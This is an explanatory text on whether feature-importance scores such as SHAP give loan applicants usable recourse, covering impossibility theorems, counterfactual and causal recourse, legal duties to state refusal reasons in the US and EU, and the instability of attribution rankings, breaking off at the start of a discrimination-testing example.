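Unlike a developer, who can retrain the model, a loan applicant can change only the information the model receives. An applicant who is refused may want recourse, meaning a change they can make to get a different decision.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that adds five times an applicant's bank balance to their annual salary and approves the loan if the total reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant who earns 75,000 dollars and has 25,000 in the bank has a total of 200,000, so the lender refuses the loan. Raising either the salary or the bank balance would bring the applicant closer to approval.

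Suppose the lender explains the refusal with Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, and the baseline is an applicant with a salary of 60,000 and a balance of 30,000. The salary then scores +15,000 and the balance −25,000. These scores correctly add up to −10,000, the difference between the applicant's total and the baseline total. But the applicant might take the negative score to mean that money in the bank counts against them, when every extra dollar raises their total by five.

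### Why a score can have the wrong sign

The applicant wants to know whether raising feature $j$ by a small amount $h$ would raise the output:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_j + h, \ldots, x_p) > f(x_1, \ldots, x_j, \ldots, x_p)$$

This compares the applicant with a slightly altered version of themselves. Complete scores instead divide up the difference from a baseline, which may be a very different person. If the model has only one feature, completeness determines the score entirely:

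$$\phi(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline distribution. Take $f(x) = x^2$ and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the score at $x = 0.5$ is 1/4 − 1/3, or about −0.08. The slope there is +1, and raising $x$ to 0.6 raises the output from 0.25 to 0.36. At $x = -0.5$ the score is also −0.08, but the slope is −1. The same score for the same model can therefore go with opposite answers to the applicant's question.

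Additional features don't remove the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete for a single baseline input $x'$ and give zero to features the model doesn't use. If the model depends only on feature $j$, that feature's score must be $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$. They conclude that these two requirements are too restrictive and propose building scores from simpler pieces. In their introductory example, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all the other features. With one feature, this is just the output, so at $x = 0.5$ the models $x$ and $1 - x$ both score 0.5. Dropping completeness therefore isn't enough to answer the applicant's question, because the two models get the same score even though raising $x$ has opposite effects on their outputs.

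An applicant who knows the model is linear can recover each slope by dividing the feature's score by the feature's distance from its baseline. For the bank balance, −25,000 divided by −5,000 gives the correct slope, 5. This works unless the feature equals its baseline value, because the score is then zero whatever the slope.

### The impossibility theorem

No such conversion exists for more flexible models, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

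- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

Linearity here is a property of the method, and the model can be nonlinear. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the neighbourhood the applicant cares about, which extends from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$, and some of the baseline lies in the outer part of this range. Second, for any behaviour the applicant asks about, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way in the neighbourhood and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can usually satisfy the second assumption, since the common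 ReLU type computes functions made of linear pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis could be that the output rises with salary near the applicant's present salary, and the alternative that it falls. The applicant sees the scores $\phi(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi(f))$, where $h$ is any rule they like. The quality of the rule depends on two numbers:

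$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f))$$

$F_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and $F_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem says that for every rule

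$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

An applicant who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2 each, which add up to 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but get the same scores. Suppose the baseline is again spread evenly between −1 and 1, the applicant's value is 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The table gives the outputs of two models at selected points, and each model's output is linear between those points.

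| Feature value | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.81 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A's output rises near 0.5 and B's falls. Both models output 0 at 0.5 and −0.3 on average, so the feature scores 0.3 in both. If neither model depends on any other feature, the other features score zero in both. A rule that uses only the scores must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $r$ for both models. Its specificity is then at most $1 - r$ and its sensitivity at most $r$, so their sum is at most 1.

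This works for any two behaviours near the applicant, because we can adjust each model far from the applicant until its average gives the score we want. For the same reason, two models that are identical near the applicant can have completely different scores.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of scores, one of which is recourse. They compare the model's average output just above the applicant's current value for a feature with its average output just below. If the model class is rich enough, complete and linear scores can't guarantee doing better than guessing which average is higher.

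The other use is finding spurious features that a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user has to tell whether a slight change in the feature leaves the model's output the same or changes it by at least $\varepsilon$. The theorem again rules out any guarantee.

Their example of a doubtful conclusion comes from a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and co-workers, who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The example doesn't fit the theorem perfectly, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, while the theorem needs a feature with many possible values. The warning about zero scores is still justified, as the small regression tree showed.

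### How often the sign misleads

The theorem only shows that misleading models exist, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how common they are in a very simple class of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, assuming the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope differ in sign for between 25% and 50% of the models.

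For example, let $n = 2$, and let the baseline have a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.6. The score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. The proof assumes a baseline mean of 0, but the stated result omits this condition. With a mean of 0.7 and the same average square, the signs differ only 8% of the time.

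The team then tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and examined 20 test examples per network. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or a decrease. For the recourse test, they predicted that increasing the feature would give the higher output whenever its score exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds. For the spurious-feature test, they used the size of the score to predict whether the output varied unusually strongly.

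SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

The recourse result is partly due to the test itself. The team rescaled the tabular data so that each feature had a mean of zero. In a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero then multiply each slope by the feature's value, which is negative for roughly half of the examples. A test that uses only the score would often fail even for this model, although dividing the score by the feature's value would recover the slope. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline of minimum values, because no feature can be below that baseline. The experiment is still a fair test of people who read a positive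 score as advice to increase the feature, but a more careful reader might do better.

### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

Some later papers misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both. *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) proves that a different set of properties is incompatible. No method can be complete, add up scores when models are added, give zero to unused features and also rank features the same way for all baselines that have the same model output. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ and the input (1, 0), the scores are (2, −1) with a baseline of (−1, −1) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 1), so the ranking reverses.

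Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem guarantees that every rule fails for some model, but a lender's actual model may be easier to interpret. The theorem doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP, though they expect a similar result. It also doesn't apply if the applicant has enough other knowledge. For instance, an applicant who knows that the lender built the model so that a higher salary never lowers the output doesn't need a score to know the direction.

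*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of models that give the applicant the same output as the real model with the smaller set that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other people, the first set allows some combination of outputs that the second doesn't. Otherwise the applicant can't use it to rule out anything about how the model treats those people.

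Marginal SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. It is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, although it still correctly measures how far each curve is above or below its average. Having explanations for any finite number of people doesn't help either.

These results are about certainty, and an explanation could make some models much more probable without excluding any pattern of outputs. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future research. They don't consider uninformative explanations useless, since a developer looking for bugs may only need a hint. But an applicant about to spend a year saving money needs something more reliable.

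### Small changes and direct queries

The gradient avoids the problem with baselines because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that aren't, if the changes to the feature are small enough. How small they must be depends on the model, and if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, no single size is small enough for every model. Günther and colleagues therefore find gradients uninformative for differentiable functions in general.

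A limit on how fast the slope changes solves this. Suppose the slope is 1 at the applicant's value and changes by at most 2 per unit, as it does for $x^2$. Raising the feature by 0.1 then raises the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Without the limit, the output could start to fall after an arbitrarily small increase in the feature.

Someone with access to the model can also simply try out different values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many queries are necessary to find out whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, they give the probability that $n$ random queries will detect such a rise as

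$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this probability is 92% for five queries. The formula overestimates it when the output peaks at the edge of the range, because only half of the surrounding interval lies within the range. The probability is then 67%. Three evenly spaced queries work better, because they always detect a rise of this size.

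The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries detect the change with a probability of over 90%. If the peak is in a corner, random search takes more than 20 million queries, while a regular grid of 59,049 always succeeds. But an applicant who asks about one feature needs only a few queries. Since applicants rarely have access to the model, the lender would have to run the queries for them.

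Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, apply this approach to lending. Their responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to a feature that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains the possible changes to feature $j$, together with any automatic consequences for other features. Suppose a 24-year-old applicant has three outstanding loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

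This question differs from the one about slopes, because a small improvement in the output doesn't help an applicant who is still below the approval threshold. Cheon and colleagues measured how often the top four features ranked by SHAP or LIME included at least one that could lead to approval if changed. Lenders often use such lists when the law requires them to give reasons.

A logistic regression refused 56.1% of the 5,842 people in the heloc dataset. Of those refused, 41.0% could get approved by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change several at once, and 22.2% had no way to get approved. SHAP listed at least one useful feature for 22.7% of the refused applicants and LIME for 7.3%. A list of separate changes could help at most 41.0%, so SHAP succeeded for about 55% of the people it could have helped and LIME for about 18%. Excluding features that nobody can change, such as age, raised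 SHAP's figure only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

For a logistic regression on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, SHAP never listed a useful feature, although 74.2% of the refused applicants could have been approved by changing one. For boosted trees on a much larger dataset, givemecredit, it listed one for 56.7% of refused applicants, out of a possible 76.0%. Cheon and colleagues' own method had perfect results, but it lists features with positive responsiveness scores, which are useful by definition, so these results don't show that people would find its lists easier to act on.

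An applicant needs to know the direction and size of a change, as well as which feature to change. In a version of givemecredit with continuous features, monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists, but changing it could lead to approval in only 20.6% of those cases. Some applicants needed a lower income. One who earned 4,100 dollars a month could be approved only by earning at least 581 dollars less.

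### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation provides this information. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement of which values would have changed the output if all other variables had stayed the same. The applicant in the first example would learn that the lender would have approved the loan with a salary of 100,000 dollars and the same bank balance, or with a balance of 30,000 dollars and the same salary.

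To find a counterfactual, the software searches for an input $x'$ that is close to the applicant's input $x$ and whose output is close to the desired value $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The method gradually increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The distance divides each change in feature $k$ by its median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, which measures how much the feature typically varies, so a change counts as small if people often differ by that amount. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing many slightly.

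The nearest counterfactual depends on these deviations. Suppose they are 20,000 for salary and 10,000 for bank balance. Raising the salary by 25,000 is a distance of 1.25, and raising the balance by 5,000 is a distance of 0.5, so the software recommends saving. If the deviation for bank balance were 2,000, its distance would be 2.5 and the software would recommend a higher salary. Neither calculation includes how easy each change would be for this applicant. The 2017 proposal therefore suggests giving people several different counterfactuals, which also helps if the nearest one involves something they can't change.

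If a counterfactual is truly the nearest one, every closer input gets the original decision, and Günther and colleagues find such a counterfactual informative even for very flexible models. But practical search methods usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual for a flexible model is reliably informative about only one point, so an applicant who does slightly more than the advice requires could still be refused.

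This can happen with real data. Cheon and colleagues describe a person who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. A counterfactual of 66% would be correct, but if the person took it as an upper limit and paid off more debt, they could lose the approval.

### Actions that change other features

Counterfactual explanations assume that all other features stay the same, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the action that would take the applicant the least effort and using a causal model to calculate its consequences.

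In their loan example, people save 30% of their salary. If $X_1$ is salary and $X_2$ is bank balance, then

$$X_2 = 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

where $U_2$ stands for everything else that affects the balance. The calculation has three steps. The applicant has 25,000 in the bank and 30% of their salary is 22,500, so $U_2$ must be 2,500. The software then sets the salary to a new value, say 85,000, and keeps $U_2$ the same. Finally, it calculates the new balance, which is 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The lender's total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, just enough for approval.

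The applicant therefore needs a raise of 10,000, while the counterfactual explanation asked for 25,000. The larger figure would be right only if the applicant saved none of the extra money. In general, the method looks for

$$A^* = \arg\min_A\; \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h\big(x^{A}\big) \ne h(x)$$

where $A$ is a set of interventions, $h$ is the lender's decision and $x^A$ contains the applicant's features after all the consequences of $A$.

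Changing one feature can also affect others, which can undo the benefit. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers want a better rice harvest. Following a counterfactual explanation, they might choose a higher field, but higher fields are colder, so the predicted harvest might not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that counterfactual advice is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person changes don't affect any others.

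### Why the causal model is rarely known

The calculation assumes that we know the equations exactly and that no hidden factor affects several features. Suppose instead that people with high salaries have more savings because they come from wealthier families, and that a raise has no effect on this applicant's balance. Records of salaries and balances could look the same as before. But after a raise of 10,000, the lender's total would be only 210,000, and the lender would refuse the applicant again.

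*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can learn a causal model from data if they assume no hidden common causes, but that this assumption can be unrealistic. If lenders study only the people they approved, collider bias can also distort the relation between salary and balance, because approval depends on both.

An experiment that gave some people a raise could show how much savings increase on average, but not how much this applicant would save, which the calculation needs. Some methods place bounds on the expected effect instead of relying on exact equations. A lender could also give the counterfactual figure and say that it assumes an unchanged balance. In this example, if the applicant saved part of the raise, the figure would be higher than necessary, but the applicant would still get the loan.

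### Obtaining the loan and repaying it

So far, recourse has meant changing the lender's decision. The target in lending is usually whether the person repays, and changing the model's output need not change whether they do. An applicant could borrow 5,000 dollars from a friend, leave the money in the bank until the lender has checked the balance and then return it. The output would change in line with the counterfactual explanation, but the applicant would be no better able to repay.

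Haufe and colleagues warn that changing a suppressor variable or an effect of the target can change a model's prediction without changing the target, the real-world outcome being predicted. People often assume both will change together. The paper compares this to treating a symptom of a genetic condition, which can alter a model's diagnosis without changing the condition. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider counterfactual advice irresponsible if its purpose is to change the real-world outcome. They are right, but an applicant who only wants the loan can still use the advice if the lender keeps the same model.

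Applicants who follow a lender's advice may still be rejected if the lender retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes a hiring model that uses applicants' activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to judge programming ability. If many rejected applicants use tools that increase their activity without improving their skills, activity will no longer indicate ability. A model retrained on the new data would learn to ignore GitHub activity, and applicants who followed the advice would have wasted their time.

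The paper calls advice performatively valid if people who follow it still get the desired decision from the best model trained after everyone has acted. Improvement-focused causal recourse is a method for finding actions that improve the target itself, such as learning to program better. This requires even more causal knowledge, because the lender or employer has to know what affects the outcome as well as how the features affect each other.

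## Lenders stating the reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses a loan often has to give reasons, even if it doesn't have to tell the applicant how to get a different decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders either send refused applicants a statement of reasons or tell them they have a right to one (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Importance scores are an obvious way to automate these statements. The software scores every feature, and the lender reports the ones that counted most against the applicant.

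### Principal reasons in American law

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adds further rules:

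- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
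- The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, such as the age of their car.
- If the lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed.

The comment also distinguishes the lender's decision from a credit score the lender may have bought from another company. When a lender uses such a score to refuse someone, a different law requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. Those factors don't replace the reasons for the refusal, because they explain the score rather than the decision.

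These duties still apply, although the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on refusal notices, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and one about sample forms. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and the CFPB was still publishing the official interpretation in August 2026. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The consumer lawyers at NCLC (2025) say people can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

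### Meaningful information in European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

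The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment doesn't mention importance scores, and this last suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a Shapley value.

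The ruling can apply to companies that only calculate scores, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The law firm Arthur Cox points to the Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a person made the final decision. The Article doesn't define these main elements.

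It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the Article 86 right in December 2026. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amended Article 113 doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the amended article postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with most duties for such systems, until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A lender could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk until then, though an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. This uncertainty doesn't affect the applicant's right under the GDPR.

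### One applicant with two principal reasons

The terms "principal reasons" and "main elements" don't specify what to compare an applicant with. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts two methods, both of which select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

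The two methods can disagree about the same applicant. The earlier lender adds five times the bank balance to the salary and requires a total of 225,000 dollars, and the applicant has a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000. Suppose that people who just qualify average 96,000 dollars in salary and 26,000 in balance, while all applicants average 80,000 and 30,000.

| | Points for salary | Points for bank balance | Total |
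|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 75,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Average of those who just qualify | 96,000 | 130,000 | 226,000 |
| Average of all applicants | 80,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 |
| Shortfall against those who just qualify | 21,000 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 5,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |

The top reason is salary in the first comparison and bank balance in the second. Both calculations are correct, and the official interpretation allows both. Here the lender could report both factors, but if a model has fifty factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison can determine whether a factor appears.

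In a model that adds up points, like this one, each shortfall is a marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed. A lender that computes marginal Shapley values with one of these two groups as the baseline is therefore following an official method. Many machine-learning models don't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender also has to choose a value function. The conditional value function can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never reads, and a notice that named such a feature would break Regulation B's rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. The marginal value function avoids this problem, but its scores can depend on how the model treats combinations of values that no real applicant has.

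The top reason can also depend on how the lender groups features. Suppose the lender records the applicant's income in five columns, for salary, bonus, overtime, commission and shares, and gives a point for every dollar in each. The shortfall of 21,000 against people who just qualify might then split into 4,800, 4,500, 4,200, 4,000 and 3,500. Each is smaller than the 5,000 for the bank balance, so the bank balance becomes the top reason, although the model's output is the same. Adding up the five shortfalls would make income the top reason again. The comment on selecting reasons doesn't specify whether lenders should do this.

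### Training the model again

Similar features cause another problem when the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can have three properties at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value.

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
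- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a difference in output.)

The proof assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property, after the idea that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For any two features in a correlated group, there must be models $f$ and $f'$ that rank them in opposite orders:

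$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f), \qquad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

A complete ranking must order $j$ and $k$, say with $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

The argument is sound but adds little to its assumption, since one fixed ranking can't match two models that rank the features differently. In practice, it matters how often this happens. If two features play identical roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two independently trained models will rank them differently half the time.

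Gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, shows how this happens. Once an early tree has used salary, a correlated feature such as bonus has less left to explain, so later trees use it less. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between their importance scores, which is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The mechanism is plausible, but the formula greatly overstates its strength. When the paper measured importance at that correlation by counting how often the trees split on each feature, the ratios were only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

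The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and describes this as an underestimate, because its test often misses instability. Correlation alone doesn't make rankings unstable. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

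A less reassuring simulation of refusal notices used 25 trained models and 10,000 artificial loan applications, with five correlated kinds of income and three unrelated features. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model. This figure appears to include everyone for whom the 25 models weren't unanimous, so any two models would disagree less often. Some of the changes were between salary and bonus, and these wouldn't appear in a notice that gave the reason as "income".

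The proposed remedy is to train $M$ models independently and average their scores:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

Features with interchangeable roles then end up roughly tied, so the ranking gives up completeness in return for stability. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced disagreements about the order of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. The number of models needed depends on the average difference $\Delta$ between two features' scores and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that difference across models. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, the paper requires

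$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For two nearly identical tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, this comes to about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the order of the two measurements still changed in about 30% of comparisons. The paper reports no changes with averages of 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so the averages of 50 were probably all identical.

The paper recommends averaging for refusal notices, but this fits Regulation B poorly. The lender used one model to refuse the applicant, and the reasons must describe what that model scored. If bonus was the deciding factor in that model, an average over 24 others that relied on salary could give the wrong reason. The Act doesn't require the reasons to stay the same under next year's model. Averaging is more useful as a warning, because it can show the lender which features to report as a group.

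The theorem concerns global scores, while a notice concerns one person. The paper argues that individual rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over people reduces variation between models. But a ranking's stability also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose half the applicants have a score of 4 for salary and 1 for bonus, and the other half have the reverse. If retraining shifts every salary score by up to 0.5 in either direction, the global averages stay close to 2.5 and their order keeps changing, but no individual's top reason changes. A global test therefore can't show whether a particular notice is stable.

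### Running the explanation again

The reasons can change even if the lender keeps the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on German credit data that confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad risk. One run of SHAP gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

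This happens because the software takes the unknown entries from a sample of other people's records, typically 100 of them, and a new sample changes the comparison slightly. In the earlier loan example, if bank balances have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, the average balance of 100 random applicants will typically be off by about 1,000 dollars, or 5,000 points. An error of that size would hardly matter with shortfalls of 5,000 and 25,000 points, but it could easily reverse the order of 22,000 and 25,000.

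Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person. For one type of neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A more careful sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On the German credit data, the top feature stayed first in about 96% of runs, so the refused applicant's example is unusual even for that dataset. Explanations could be unstable even when the model made a prediction with high confidence.

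The usual check of stability, which measures the overall distance between two sets of scores, can miss changes in the order of features. The team found differences that looked negligible by this measure on every dataset. Small changes can still reorder features whose scores are close together, and a refusal notice gives the order without the scores.

This variation is a calculation error, unlike disagreement between two trained models. If the lender has chosen all applicants as its comparison group, its model has one correct set of scores, which each sample only approximates. For a model that adds up points, the lender can avoid the error by calculating the group averages once. For other models, it can use a larger sample or average several runs. In one test, calculating explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a few extra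 runs per refusal seem practical.

Repeatability alone isn't enough, because the method used to achieve it can slightly change what the scores measure. The common shortcut of replacing the training data with a small set of typical records gives nearly the same scores every time, but it changes the comparison group. For decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features under this shortcut differed substantially from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with ordinary random samples.

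### Explanations between opposed parties

An engineer explaining a model to a colleague usually wants to be accurate, but a lender explaining a refusal may also want to avoid complaints, protect its formula or draw attention away from a controversial feature. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Raidl, von Luxburg and the legal scholar Michèle Finck argue that explanation algorithms can't achieve the law's aims when the explainer has such conflicting interests. Realistic models allow many different explanations, and the explainer chooses which one to give.

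In the loan example, a lender that would rather not discuss income could make bank balance the top reason by comparing the applicant with all applicants or by keeping the five kinds of income separate. Every number would be correct, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that another standard calculation put income first. If the lender used small samples, it could even repeat the calculation until it got an order it liked.

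Lenders still have a reasonable case for using scores. They have to explain every refusal, and Regulation B requires only a short list of factors. Scores can supply that list quickly, using the same procedure for every applicant. The official methods are themselves a simple form of importance score. An employee picking reasons by hand would have at least as much freedom to choose convenient ones.

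Scores can also reveal serious errors in an applicant's data, whichever comparison the lender chooses. Suppose the lender had recorded the applicant's bank balance as 2,500 dollars instead of 25,000. Its shortfall would be 117,500 points against people who just qualify and 137,500 against all applicants. Bank balance would be the top reason in both cases, even if the lender split up the income, so the applicant would have a reason to check the figure. The lender's freedom to choose matters most when several factors contribute similar amounts.

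The objection by Bordt and co-workers is a strong reason not to rely on the lender's word, though scores can still be useful in refusal notices. Regulators could limit the lender's freedom by requiring it to choose the comparison group, value function and feature groups before it sees any applications. Someone independent would also need enough access to repeat the calculation. The applicant can't repeat it from a list of four factors, and lenders will often object that their models are trade secrets.

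The Court of Justice of the European Union partly addressed this in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria can't keep a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This matters because the Austrian court had found clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the applicant was factually wrong, and she could hardly have proved that from the explanation alone.

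## Regulators checking a hiring model for discrimination

A regulator usually wants to know whether a hiring model disadvantages a whole group of applicants who share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law bans discrimination. The attribute's importance score is not a reliable test of this, because it can be high in a fair model and zero in an unfair one. People still expect feature-importance tools to verify that protected attributes don't influence decisions, as Haufe and colleagues note.

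### A test that understates ability

Suppose an employer hires people using a written test. For half of the applicants, the test understates ability by 10 points, perhaps because of its wording. Ability $U$ follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If $A$ is 1 for the affected group and 0 for everyone else, the test score is

$$T = U - 10A$$

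The employer wants people with an ability of at least 70 and can choose between two models. The corrected model computes $T + 10A$, which equals $U$. The blind model ignores the group and returns $T$. With either model, the employer hires everyone for whom the model's output is at least 70.

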